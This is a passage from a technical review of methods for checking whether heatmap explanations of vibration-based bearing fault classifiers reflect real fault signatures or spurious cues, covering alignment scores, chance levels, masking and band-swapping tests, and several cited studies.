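The same study shows how the choice of axis can hide a shortcut. A network classified heartbeats from electrocardiograms with 95.3% accuracy. For a normal beat, the importance over time suggested that the network relied on the sharp central spike, as a cardiologist might expect. But when importance was computed over frequency, much of it fell on frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal. Frequency zero was the most important frequency in 44.3% of the test recordings. A constant offset in a vibration sensor could mislead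 a fault classifier in the same way, and a heatmap over the waveform might not reveal it.

More recent methods find important frequencies by hiding parts of the signal. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025, FreqRISE and FLEXtime, and introduces a third, XACT. FreqRISE hides thousands of random sets of frequencies and records how the classifier's output changes. FLEXtime divides the signal into frequency bands and learns which few bands are enough to preserve the prediction. XACT extends this learning to spectrograms and wavelets, which both show energy by time and frequency.

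One study compared XACT, FreqRISE and LRP on artificial telephone-keypad signals, in which two tones define each class and up to four others are irrelevant. Across the signals, 97.0% of the two points that XACT ranked highest were correct, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE and 83.6% for LRP. The irrelevant tones occurred at random in all the classes, so the network had no reason to rely on them. The experiment therefore tests whether a method ignores irrelevant tones, but not whether it reveals that a network relies on a spurious correlation. On real speech and sleep recordings, no method was best on every criterion.

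A medical example is closer to the bearing problem. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, studied a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor, whose signal contains the heart rate, twice that frequency, and interference from movement. They used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients as the input changes from a neutral starting point, usually zero, to its actual value. The method assigned importance to the heart rate and its double in an example where the estimate was within one beat per minute of the truth, but to unrelated frequencies in another where it was wrong by almost 27. Removing the 3% most important frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for removing the 3% most important moments.

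Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen axis can produce clean-looking but misleading maps, and that their method alone cannot prove how a model behaves. The same warnings apply to the envelope spectrum, which does not represent the frequency of the ringing. If a network trained on waveforms relies on that frequency, the attribution method still divides the score among the rates at which the envelope rises and falls.

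### Alignment scores and performance on real damage

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* defines two scores for the match. Let φ_i be the importance of frequency i in the envelope spectrum, and let I be the set of frequencies within 2% of BPFO or one of its harmonics. The informative attribution share (IAS) is

IAS = Σ_{i in I} |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

The informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR), in decibels, is

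ISNR = 10·log₁₀( Σ_{i in I} φ_i² / Σ_{i not in I} φ_i² )

The second score is useful because many tiny values outside the fault bands can add up and lower the IAS. Suppose 10 frequencies in the fault bands each have an importance of 1, and 990 others each have 0.02. The fault bands stand out in the heatmap, but their IAS is only 34%. The ISNR squares the values, which makes the small ones negligible, and is 14 dB.

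The 2023 experiment used Paderborn recordings of six healthy bearings, six with artificial outer-ring damage and five with outer-ring damage that developed in lifetime tests. The researchers trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and an LSTM, which reads a signal step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. They trained all three to separate healthy bearings from artificially damaged ones at 1,500 revolutions a minute, and tested them on real damage at the same speed and then at 900 revolutions a minute.

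For comparison, they built a simple rule that reports a fault when the share of envelope energy at BPFO and its harmonics exceeds a threshold. They chose the best threshold separately for each dataset, an advantage the networks did not have. In the table, precision is the percentage of reported faults that were real, and recall is the percentage of real faults that the model reported.

| Model | Training data: precision / recall | Real damage, same speed: precision / recall | Real damage, new speed: precision / recall |
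|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.2 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 95.6 | 99.4 / 58.1 |
| LSTM | 99.5 / 99.3 | 99.1 / 81.4 | 99.6 / 52.4 |
| Fully connected | 98.0 / 99.6 | 95.8 / 63.9 | 48.7 / 46.2 |
| Energy threshold | 94.9 / 81.5 | 70.1 / 75.1 | 65.7 / 84.4 |

All three networks did almost equally well on the training data, so those scores gave no basis for choosing between them. On faults that the energy threshold could detect, the convolutional network had the highest alignment score, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Their recall on real damage followed the same order.

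This is encouraging, but the ranking covers only three networks, and two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. The researchers computed the alignment with Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP, Shapley values and LIME. The first two use gradients, and the other two measure how the output changes when parts of the input are replaced. None of them is Grad-CAM, so the result does not show that alignment computed from Grad-CAM maps would predict performance.

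The paper also does not report holding back any healthy bearings for the tests. A network that had memorised the six healthy bearings and classified everything else as faulty could have scored well on real damage. Vieira and colleagues obtained near-chance scores on unseen Paderborn bearings, which is a reason to repeat the alignment study with unseen healthy bearings.

*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* reports that alignment was low for all three networks at the new speed, though the convolutional network and the LSTM still scored above the fully connected one. The calculation may explain part of the drop. The segments last a quarter of a second, so the points in their spectra are 4 Hz apart. At 900 revolutions a minute, BPFO is about 45.8 Hz and its 2% band runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz. The nearest points are at 44 and 48 Hz, so the band for BPFO itself contains no points.

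### The match to expect by chance

A share of importance means little until the auditor knows what share an uninformative heatmap would get. Let F be the fault frequency. A band that extends 2% either side of its k-th multiple has a width of 0.04·k·F. For the first ten multiples, the widths add up to

0.04·F·(1 + 2 + … + 10) = 2.2·F

The range from zero to the tenth multiple is 10·F wide, so the bands cover 22% of it. A uniform heatmap would place about 22% of its importance in the fault bands, so a share near that is no evidence that the network relies more on them than on other frequencies. For a tolerance t and n multiples, this chance level is t·(n + 1). It falls to 11% with a 1% tolerance and ten multiples, and to 8% with a 2% tolerance and three multiples.

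The chance level also depends on where the spectrum ends. The Paderborn signals have 64,000 samples per second, so an envelope spectrum can extend to 32,000 Hz. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, BPFO is about 76.3 Hz, and its ten bands cover 168 Hz, or 0.5% of that range. A share of 22% would be about forty times the chance level. If two papers report the same share but used different ranges, their shares may therefore be very different multiples of the chance level.

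The same correction applies to ISNR. A uniform heatmap scores −5.5 dB over the range up to the tenth multiple and −22.8 dB over the full range, so a negative value can still be well above chance. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* treats negative values on hard-to-detect faults as evidence that the networks used other features. They may have, but a negative value alone does not establish it.

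Comparing the heatmap with a uniform one is also a lenient test, because attribution methods tend to give more importance to stronger components. Kechris and colleagues prove that, for a simple network with one filter, the importance of a single tone equals its amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π. A heatmap can therefore highlight the fault bands merely because the signal is strong there.

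An auditor can correct for some of this by calculating the same share for false fault frequencies, for example a hundred values of F between 60 and 140 Hz, leaving out values near BPFO, BPFI and the multiples of shaft speed. If the share at the true BPFO is no higher than most of the shares at the false frequencies, the heatmap does not distinguish BPFO from other frequencies. For Grad-CAM, the bands should be at least as wide as one heatmap cell. Otherwise, a wide cell centred on the fault frequency would spread most of its importance outside the band. The auditor then has to recalculate the chance level for the wider bands.

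### What a match leaves open

Even if the share of the heatmap inside the fault bands is far above chance, this does not show that the network uses the fault signature, because other vibration frequencies can fall in the same bands. For the Paderborn bearing at 1,500 revolutions a minute (25 a second), Chen and colleagues give fault frequencies of 76.32 Hz for the outer ring (BPFO) and 123.68 Hz for the inner ring (BPFI). The third multiple of shaft speed is 75 Hz, 1.7% below BPFO, and the fifth is 125 Hz, 1.1% above BPFI. These percentage gaps stay the same at higher multiples, so every 2% band around a multiple of BPFO also contains a multiple of shaft speed.

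Suppose a laboratory left the shaft slightly misaligned whenever it mounted a damaged bearing, which made the vibration rise and fall at multiples of shaft speed. A network that detected only the misalignment could get an excellent alignment score. Narrower bands would not solve the problem for quarter-second segments, because their frequency points are 4 Hz apart and cannot separate 75 from 76.3 Hz. The auditor would need segments of at least about a second and a tolerance below 1.7%.

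The expected frequencies of different faults can also nearly coincide. In the CWRU bearing at 30 turns a second, the third multiple of BPFO is 322.6 Hz and the second multiple of BPFI is 324.9 Hz. They differ by 0.7%, so importance there would count as a match for either fault.

Even when a band contains nothing but the fault, the heatmap shows where the evidence lies, not which property of it matters. Consider a network whose fault score is simply the average energy of the envelope. If the envelope is 1 + m·cos(2π·BPFO·t), its average energy is

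score = 1 + m²/2

With a silent signal as the baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to the constant level, m²/2 to BPFO and 0 to every other frequency. If the auditor leaves out the constant level, the map aligns perfectly with the expected fault frequency. The map is also faithful, because removing the BPFO component would lower the score by m²/2. But the network measures only energy, so it would give the same score if the impacts came at 80 Hz or if a loose cover rattled equally hard.

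*Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* found that all three networks had much higher alignment on faults that the energy threshold could detect. By definition, those faults have a large share of their envelope energy at BPFO and its harmonics, so a network that measured only energy would show the same pattern. The differences between the three networks on the same kind of fault are better evidence of what the networks rely on.

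Lu and colleagues' network has a similar ambiguity. After its convolutional blocks, it keeps only the largest value in each feature map and discards its position. A filter that responds to any narrow peak would therefore produce the same output for peaks at orders 3.05 and 4.95, unless its receptive field is wide enough to include neighbouring peaks or the edge of the spectrum. The Grad-CAM map would still highlight the fault frequency, because the peak is there.

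Chen and colleagues had their network predict the fault frequency so that an engineer could compare it with BPFO or BPFI. To discourage the network from memorising one frequency per class, they stretched or compressed half of the training segments in time and adjusted the target frequency accordingly. On the Paderborn data, 79% of the segments classified as faulty had a predicted frequency within 5 Hz of the theoretical value. Of these, 0.03% were misclassified, compared with 15.31% of the segments where the gap exceeded 20 Hz.

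The predicted frequency therefore helps identify doubtful diagnoses, although the classifier's ordinary confidence score was slightly better at this. The predicted frequency is much weaker evidence that the network measures the rate of the blows. Each segment lasts 16 milliseconds, which is 1.2 times the interval between outer-ring blows. The researchers accept that this is too short to measure a repetition and presume that the network relies on other characteristics, such as how quickly the ringing dies away. The network could therefore match BPFO to within a few hertz without using the periodicity that defines it. The check also misses errors that affect both outputs. When the network misclassified an inner-ring fault as healthy, it usually predicted the frequency value for a healthy bearing too.

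One approach is to test whether the network is sensitive to a chosen signal characteristic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) uses simulated high-frequency resonances to represent characteristics that engineers would recognise. Researchers use such examples to compute a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's internal values that separates signals with the characteristic from signals without it. If moving in that direction raises the fault score, the network is sensitive to the characteristic. This method can test only characteristics that someone has thought to simulate, and the direction may also reflect other differences between the examples.

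### When the heatmap does not match

A low alignment score can have a physical explanation. The signal from an inner-ring fault swells once per shaft turn, which adds peaks one shaft frequency above and below each multiple of BPFI. For the Paderborn bearing, the first pair lies at 98.7 and 148.7 Hz, outside the 2% band around 123.68 Hz. Lu and colleagues found that their inner-ring example had weaker peaks and more peaks outside the expected bands than their outer-ring example. An auditor can add bands for these side peaks, but if the new bands are as wide as the existing ones, the chance level over ten multiples rises from 22% to about half. Using fewer multiples or narrower bands lowers the chance level and keeps the score informative.

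Some faults also lack the classic symptoms. Damage that roughens a whole track has no single edge for the balls to strike, so it may raise the general noise without producing a clear peak at BPFO. A network that detects such damage from the noise would have a low alignment score but a valid basis for its decision. In the 2023 Paderborn experiment, the energy threshold missed 18.5% of the faults in the training data, while the convolutional network missed 0.1%. Alignment scores were much lower on the faults that the threshold missed. *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* concludes that the networks detect these faults from different characteristics. It proposes that a trustworthy model should use the classic symptoms where they exist and still perform well where they do not.

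This standard is reasonable, but for faults without classic symptoms, a low score is equally consistent with the network detecting a subtle effect of the damage or using a shortcut, such as recognising individual bearings. The auditor should therefore report alignment separately for faults with and without the classic symptoms, since an average would hide the difference. For faults without them, the expected fault frequencies can't show which explanation is right. The auditor can instead compare the frequencies that the heatmap highlights with the list of spurious cues, and check whether the same feature separates healthy from damaged bearings that the network has never seen.

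## Changing the signal to test what the classifier uses

Grad-CAM can mark regions that have no effect on the network's score, so a heatmap that lines up with the fault frequencies does not prove that the output depends on them. To test whether it does, an auditor can alter the marked region, run the network again and record how much the score changes, then repeat the test on an unmarked region of the same size for comparison.

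| Altering the marked region | Altering an unmarked region | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | Small change | The heatmap is faithful at this scale |
| Large change | Large change | The network uses more than the heatmap shows, or any damage to the input upsets it |
| Small change | Large change | The heatmap points to the wrong place |
| Small change | Small change | Either region is enough on its own, or the evidence is spread over the whole input |

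Without the comparison, a large change means little, because some networks react to any hole in their input. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, by Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), uses a standard way of building the comparison in. The program masks the input in small steps, once starting with the most important points and once starting with the least important. If P_most(i) and P_least(i) are the probabilities of the original class after i steps, the degradation score over m steps is

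DS = (1/m) · Σ_i (P_least(i) − P_most(i))

Suppose the probability falls to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 when the important points are removed first, and to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 when they are removed last. The differences are 0.35, 0.60 and 0.60, and their mean, DS, is 0.52. A heatmap no better than a random ordering scores about zero. Random masking can also serve as the comparison. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) uses it this way on vibration spectrograms.

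Masking part of the signal can change the classifier's scores a lot while barely changing the probability of a fault. If the "fault" score is 9.2 higher than the "healthy" score, the probability of a fault is 99.99%. If masking halves this difference to 4.6, the probability is still 99%. The auditor should therefore record the difference between the two scores as well as the probability.

### The SKF experiment

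In the best-known test of this kind on bearings, a 2021 study at SKF, Liefstingh and colleagues trained two networks on CWRU spectrograms. The spectrograms fell into twelve classes, one for healthy bearings and eleven for combinations of fault location and fault size. On a fixed split, the smaller network reached 94.8% accuracy and the larger one, with about 6.5 million parameters, reached 96.9%. Each faulty bearing belongs to only one class, so a network can name the class by recognising the assembly.

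The Grad-CAM heatmaps of both networks showed horizontal bands at the resonances of the rig. This suggested that the networks used the average energy at each frequency and ignored how the energy varied over time. To check, the researchers altered the test spectrograms in two ways:

- **Removing time structure.** They replaced each row of the spectrogram with its average, which leaves a picture of perfectly even horizontal stripes.
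- **Frequency normalisation.** They scaled each row to the same total energy before taking logarithms, which leaves the variation over time but makes all frequencies equally strong on average.

In both networks, removing the time structure barely changed accuracy, but frequency normalisation made it collapse, and only a few classes retained some accuracy.

Even the remaining accuracy was doubtful. When the researchers gave the network a spectrogram of random noise, it classified it with high confidence as OR021, an outer-ring fault 0.021 inches across. Noise with equal energy at all frequencies has a flat average profile, and so does any spectrogram after frequency normalisation. The network may therefore tend to classify flat profiles as OR021, in which case it would classify the real OR021 recordings correctly by accident. Counting how many normalised recordings from the other classes were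 also classified as OR021 would test this.

Two further observations supported the same conclusion. The researchers grouped the heatmaps for a given defect by their patterns, and the groups corresponded to sensor locations. Moving the sensor does not change the rate of the blows, but it changes the path from the bearing to the sensor and therefore the resonances. In some cases, the network also predicted the right class when given the Grad-CAM heatmap instead of the spectrogram. This result is weak evidence because Grad-CAM computes each heatmap for a particular class, so the heatmap itself could reveal that class.

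The study then repeated the experiment on a second rig, at SKF, with type 6206 bearings. Their outer rings had rectangular defects from 0.1 to 8 mm long, and the researchers recorded them at 1,500 revolutions a minute under four loads and in four mounting positions. As before, the heatmaps marked resonances, removing time structure had little effect on performance, and frequency normalisation reduced it sharply. But neither network identified any healthy recording correctly, so both had an F1 score of zero for that class. The second experiment therefore confirms the earlier findings only for how such networks tell one defect size from another, not for how they tell damage from health.

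### What the two alterations can establish

The two alterations split the content of a spectrogram neatly. With S for the vibration at its source and H for the rig's amplification, the energy in the spectrogram is |H(f)|²·|S(t, f)|². Dividing a row by its total gives

|H(f)|²·|S(t, f)|² / Σ_t |H(f)|²·|S(t, f)|² = |S(t, f)|² / Σ_t |S(t, f)|²

Frequency normalisation cancels the rig's factor exactly, but it also removes the average strength of the source at each frequency. If damage adds energy between 3 and 5 kHz, normalisation erases that energy along with the rig resonance. The collapse is evidence that the networks needed the average profile, but it does not show how much of that profile came from the rig and how much from the damage.

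One objection is that the spectrograms had already blurred the separate strikes together, so averaging the rows removed very little information about the strike rate. The spectrograms did show slower rhythms, such as the once-per-turn rise in the signal from an inner-ring fault. Averaging removed these, and the networks classified just as well without them. The result therefore holds for networks with this common kind of input, but it does not show that a network would ignore the strike rate if its input preserved it.

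The altered spectrograms are also unlike anything in the training data, and at least one network gave confident answers to meaningless noise. This weakens the evidence from the second alteration much more than the evidence from the first. The network still sorted evenly striped spectrograms into twelve classes almost as well as before, even though they were as unfamiliar as the normalised ones, and this could hardly be luck. The average profile is therefore enough for the networks to make their decisions. It is less certain that they need it, because the collapse in accuracy on normalised spectrograms might be partly due to the unfamiliar input. Training a new network on normalised spectrograms would have shown whether they still contained enough information to classify the faults, but the study reports no such training.

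### Changing the resonance instead of erasing it

Later work by one of the SKF researchers, Cees Taal, suggests a gentler alteration. In a 2025 paper, Ngo-The, Taal and Antoni, in *Bearing Spall Size Estimation Under Varying Speed Conditions*, cite the 2021 study as evidence that such networks generalise poorly, and remove the rig's influence by arithmetic. The rolling elements repeatedly load and unload a damaged outer ring, and this force has a component f_k at the k-th multiple of the strike rate. The sensor measures it as

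c_k(Ω) = H(k·Ω) · f_k

where Ω is the strike rate. The second multiple at half speed lies at the same frequency as the first multiple at full speed, so the rig amplifies both equally:

c_2(Ω/2) / c_1(Ω) = f_2 / f_1

Five pairs of speeds, from 300 and 600 up to 1,500 and 3,000 revolutions per minute, gave closely matching ratios in recordings of one bearing with a growing defect. Before the correction, the strengths of the multiples followed a different pattern at each speed.

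Baggeröhr, Taal and Gryllias took the next step in *Estimating Spall Severity in Rolling Element Bearings* (2026), training a network on artificial resonances. They multiplied measurements from the same kind of experiment by randomly generated versions of H, each with one or two peaks between 50 and 1,000 Hz with a gain of up to 5 decibels. The network estimated the length of the damaged patch with an average error of about 0.61 mm on test data whose resonances differed from those in training. The result is promising, but the data come from a single bearing and the same formula generated all the resonances, so data from a real second machine would be a harder test.

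An auditor can use the same idea without training anything. Passing a recording through a filter with an extra resonance changes the profile of the spectrogram but not the rate of the impacts. The result looks more like a recording from another machine than a picture of stripes does. If the diagnosis changes, the network was relying on the profile. For a spectrogram of bearing ringing, the filter's peaks would have to lie at a few thousand hertz. Their size should be based on measurements, for example of one healthy bearing mounted repeatedly. A much stronger filter would again give the network unfamiliar input.

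### Removing frequency bands from the sounds of 14 machines

The SKF researchers visually compared heatmaps with the effects of altering the signal. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) measured the agreement between the two on recordings of 14 types of machine, including bearings, gearboxes, fans and several toys. They divided the 0–8,000 Hz range into five bands of 1,600 Hz. For each recording, they calculated the heatmap's average importance for each band, then set that band to zero and measured the absolute change in the network's output.

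Spearman's rank correlation expresses how well the two orderings agree. With five bands, and d the difference between a band's two ranks, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

ρ is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If the rankings from the heatmap and the removal test differ only in the order of two neighbouring bands, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

| Machine | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Occlusion |
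|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | −0.054 | 0.424 | 0.311 | 0.889 |
| Gearbox | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.332 | 0.595 |
| Fan | 0.239 | 0.389 | 0.292 | 0.976 |
| ToyCar | 0.922 | 0.480 | 0.225 | 0.878 |
| ToyTrain | −0.253 | 0.380 | 0.509 | 0.961 |
| All 14 machines | 0.536 | 0.530 | 0.400 | 0.884 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Occlusion hides small patches of the spectrogram one at a time and records how the output changes.

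Grad-CAM's ordering of the bands was nearly perfect for ToyCar but had essentially no relation to the bands that mattered for bearings. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients have almost the same overall figure, but Grad-CAM ranged from −0.25 to 0.92 across machines, while Integrated Gradients stayed between 0.35 and 0.95. An engineer who has only the overall figure cannot tell whether Grad-CAM's ordering is accurate for a particular machine.

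The overall figure also slightly overstates the correlation for Grad-CAM, because Buck and colleagues average the values after a transformation (Fisher's z) that stretches those near 1 and so gives high correlations more weight. The plain average of the 14 Grad-CAM values is 0.44. The p-values are harder to interpret. One machine has a correlation of 0.781 with p = 0.186, while another has 0.209 with p = 0.002, so the sizes of the correlations are a better guide.

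Occlusion's score of 0.884 may overstate its lead over the other methods, because occlusion and the test used to score it both set parts of the spectrogram to zero and measure the change in output. If the network reacts strangely to zeros, the reaction will affect both results in the same way and make them agree. Buck and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. A fairer test would change the patches in a different way from occlusion, for instance by replacing them with sound from another recording.

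The network in this study was an anomaly detector trained only on normal recordings, not a fault classifier. Its output is a score that grows with the distance between a new recording and the normal ones. Removing a band can therefore raise the score simply because a machine with a silent band sounds abnormal. In a classifier, the same removal would be expected to lower the score of a fault whose evidence lay in that band. The study uses absolute changes, so it treats rises and falls alike. Removing a loud band also alters the recording most, and the heatmaps concentrated on the low and middle frequencies, where most of the energy usually lies. Some of the agreement between the heatmaps and the effects of removal could come from loudness. Ranking the bands by energy alone and correlating that ranking with the effects of removal would show how much.

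Five wide bands can show that a heatmap points to the wrong part of the spectrum, as they did for bearings, but they cannot separate a fault signature from a spurious cue. A resonance that shifts from 3.0 to 2.8 kHz stays within the second band, and in an envelope spectrum, BPFO, BPFI and mains hum would all lie in the first. With only five bands, a heatmap can also score well by chance on a single recording. Of the 120 possible orderings, five have a correlation of at least 0.9 with a given one, so an uninformative heatmap would score that well about 4% of the time. Averaging over the 200 test recordings of each machine helps, though these are not independent.

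For an audit, the bands have to be narrower and placed according to the physics, with one for each resonance, each multiple of BPFO, and each item on the list of spurious cues. As with alignment scores, each band should still be at least as wide as one heatmap cell.

### Masking a trained network or training a new one

Buck and colleagues also retrained the network with one frequency band removed at a time. With the full spectrum, the average AUROC was 73.5% on one set of seven machines and 72.0% on the other. Without the lowest band, it fell to 63.0% and 67.5%. Without the highest, it rose to 76.8% on the first set and fell to 69.0% on the second.

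They interpret these numbers as showing which frequencies the model relies on. But retraining produces a different network, whose score depends on what the remaining data contain. The original network may have relied on something else.

Suppose half the recordings are healthy and half are faulty. The faulty ones contain both mains hum and peaks at BPFO, and the healthy ones contain neither, so either cue alone identifies the fault perfectly. Also suppose that the original network uses only the hum.

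| Band removed | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy of a network trained without the band |
|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 50% | 100% |
| BPFO peaks | 100% | 100% |

Masking shows that the original network depends completely on the hum, although retraining suggests that neither band matters. To find out what a finished classifier uses, an auditor has to mask its input without changing its weights. Buck and colleagues mention retraining in one place as the source of the reference values, but they use masking to define the change in prediction, on which the correlations are based.

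Once the audit has found a shortcut, the engineer can retrain the network to test whether it can do without it. If a network trained without the hum band does as well on unseen bearings as the original, the engineer can filter out the hum without hurting performance. If it does much worse, the data may have contained little else to learn from.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. In their review of earlier work, Baer and colleagues describe a method by Turbé and others that includes masked examples in training, so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the network. This makes the masking test easier to interpret, but it also changes what the network learns, because a network that often loses one cue during training may learn to rely on a second. The method therefore suits an engineer who plans the audit before training and will use that same network in service. It cannot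 be used to audit a classifier that has already been trained.

### When removal leaves evidence behind

A small change in the classifier's output after masking may mean the masking failed. In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect short bursts of noise they had added to speech. The heatmap from GradSHAP, a gradient-based method, marked the burst correctly, but the usual deletion test gave it a poor score.

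The test multiplied each point of the spectrogram by 1 − M, where M is the point's importance in the heatmap, scaled from 0 to 1. A point with an importance of 0.6 therefore kept 40% of its strength, a reduction of about 8 decibels, and enough of the noise remained for the network to detect it. Grad-CAM heatmaps also fade gradually, so using them as masks in this way can leave the same kind of residue. The auditor should instead set an importance threshold and completely remove every point above it.

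Gupta and colleagues then studied networks that detect computer-generated voices. They replaced the soft heatmap with a mask that removed the most important speech sounds entirely. For voices from one generator, FastSpeech2, this lowered the network's probability by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.001 for the soft map (both with Integrated Gradients). But removing speech sounds at random lowered it by 0.27. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing whole sounds, and only 0.08 from using the heatmap to choose them.

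Machine signals offer several places for evidence to survive:

- A fault signature in the envelope spectrum has peaks at many multiples of the fault frequency. Removing the one at 107.5 Hz leaves those at 215 and 322.5 Hz.
- Mains hum at 60 Hz usually has companions at 120 and 180 Hz.
- A resonance has wide flanks, and a narrow cut through its centre leaves them standing.

Evidence spread over the whole spectrum is even harder to remove. In the earlier example of two assemblies that differ slightly at each of 400 frequencies, a classifier that adds up all the frequencies is wrong 2.3% of the time. Setting any 40 of the frequencies to the midpoint between the assemblies raises the error only to 2.9%, and setting 200 raises it only to 7.9%. A band-by-band test would find no important band and might pass a network that only recognises the assembly. Frequency normalisation would reveal this because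 it changes the whole profile at once.

Redundant cues cause a similar problem. If a network reports a fault whenever it detects either hum or BPFO peaks, removing only one from a signal that contains both doesn't change the diagnosis. The auditor can remove cues in pairs, or keep one cue and remove all the others to see whether that cue is enough for a diagnosis.

### Replacement values that look like a class

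Masking must replace what it removes with some value, and no value is neutral for every network. In many spectrograms, zero represents silence. A healthy bearing is quiet in the resonance band, so zeroing that band in a faulty recording makes it resemble a healthy one, and the fault score drops as it should. Zeroing the same band in a healthy recording leaves it looking healthy. Heatmaps of faulty recordings would therefore pass the deletion test and those of healthy recordings would fail, even if both correctly showed what the network uses.

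Baer and colleagues looked for such differences on four public sets of time series, with two network designs and five attribution methods. Grad-CAM was not among them. They replaced values with zero, random noise, local averages, inverted signals and a range of constants, and found that how well masking worked depended on the class. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes. They propose subtracting a penalty for two classes:

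adjusted DS = average DS − ½ · |DS_1 − DS_0|

If the heatmaps of one class score 1 and those of the other score 0, the average is 0.5, which looks fairly good, but the adjusted score is 0. For an audit, it is simpler to report the scores for each class separately, with at least two kinds of replacement. A conclusion that holds only when the replacement is zero probably reflects how the classifier responds to zeros, not which parts of the signal it uses.

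A follow-up the same year, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), compared deletion scores with how well heatmaps located artificial features whose positions were known. Each signal was 150 points of noise with one feature, such as a pulse or a short sine wave, at a random place. The two classes differed only in the feature's height or length. On seven of the eight datasets, heatmaps located the feature better in the class where it was taller or longer, but on six of the eight, deletion scores were better for the other class. For individual signals, the correlation between the two measures was between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

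Deletion tests still have value despite the weak correlation, because they measure something different from location scores. A network may need only the edge of a raised section to recognise it. A heatmap that marks just that edge is faithful to the network, but it would score badly on location because it covers little of the feature. The weak correlation also limits what a good deletion score can show. It is evidence that the heatmap marks something the network uses, but an auditor still needs physics to decide whether that something is the fault.

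### Swapping bands and moving the blows

Replacing part of a signal with real signal is better than replacing it with zeros. To test whether a network uses the band below 100 Hz, an auditor can replace that band in a recording of a faulty machine with the same band from a recording of a healthy machine at the same speed and load. Both parts are real measurements, though their combination is artificial. Making the replacement on the waveform, with filters that overlap smoothly, avoids an abrupt change at the edge of the band.

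The splice itself may still disturb the network, so a second swap, between two faulty recordings of the same class, is needed to estimate that effect. Suppose the swap with a healthy recording lowers the fault score's lead by 3.0, and the swap within the class lowers it by 0.5. Then about 2.5 of the drop comes from differences between the classes in that band. Inserting the faulty band into a healthy recording tests whether the band alone can trigger an alarm.

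The same idea would answer the complaint about unfamiliar input in the SKF study. Let L(t, f) be the logarithmic spectrogram of a recording from class A, and let m_A(f) and m_B(f) be the average profiles of classes A and B. The altered picture is

L′(t, f) = L(t, f) − m_A(f) + m_B(f)

The modified spectrogram keeps the variation over time from class A but has the typical profile of class B. Unlike a normalised spectrogram, it has a profile similar to those in the training data. A network that classifies it as B is relying on the profile. A network that still classifies it as A is relying on the variation over time or on the recording's small departures from the average profile.

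Swapping a band also swaps any spurious cue that shares the band with the fault signature. To isolate the strike rate, the auditor has to change the timing of the strikes without changing their sound. At 12,000 samples per second, an outer-ring fault in the CWRU bearing at 30 turns a second produces a strike about every 112 samples. Where the ringing dies away before the next strike, a program can cut the recording in the quiet stretches and lengthen or shorten each one by a random amount, up to 30 samples, while keeping the total length the same. This hardly changes the resonances or the energy, but it spreads out and lowers the peak at the strike rate (BPFO).

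After this change, a network that measures the impact rate should become less certain of an outer-ring fault, while the output of one that responds to resonances or to the number of impacts should stay the same. The control is the same recording, cut at the same places and rejoined unchanged. The test needs clean recordings in which the impacts are visible. It also needs an input that can show the impact rate, so it would not work on spectrograms like those in the SKF study.

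### Stability under noise and across training runs

Engineers sometimes treat a stable heatmap as trustworthy. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on networks that predict how many more flights a jet engine will last, using NASA's simulated engine data. For an LSTM network, they computed maps over sensors and time with Integrated Gradients and occlusion. For a transformer, they used its attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different moments in time. They did not test Grad-CAM.

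| Method | Change in forecast after zeroing the top 20% of cells | Similarity of maps after adding noise | Similarity of maps from two training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention | 12.6 cycles | 0.98 | Not measured |

The similarities are rank correlations over 40 test engines. All three methods gave almost identical maps after slight noise was added to the sensor readings, yet zeroing the cells that attention marked changed the forecast only about a third as much as zeroing those the other methods marked. A stable map can therefore be a poor guide to what the network uses. For example, a map that is the same for every input would be perfectly stable but useless to the engineer. The gap between the methods is less certain than it looks, because the attention map came from a different network and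 the paper gives no figure for zeroing cells at random.

*LiteInception* (2026), a paper on faults in light aircraft, adds noise for the opposite purpose, on the reasoning that a genuine heatmap should lose its focus and spread out when noise is strong enough to destroy the relevant features. Both expectations are reasonable, because the heatmap should stay much the same under noise too weak to affect the diagnosis and change under noise strong enough to ruin it. Neither test distinguishes a fault signature from a shortcut, since strong noise masks mains hum as readily as it masks the blows.

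The last column of the table matters more for an audit. The two training runs used the same data and design and differed only in their random starting point, but their maps agreed only moderately. Either the two networks rely on different features, or the attribution method is imprecise. An auditor can test this by masking each network's input according to its own map and then according to the other network's map. If each network is affected clearly more when its own map is used, the networks rely on different features. If both maps work equally well on both networks, the maps disagree mostly about cells that have little effect on either network's output.

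When the networks do differ, a conclusion about one does not apply to the others. A company that retrains its classifier every month, even on nearly the same recordings, would have to repeat the masking tests on each new version before using it.

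## Planting a known cue to test whether the heatmap reveals it

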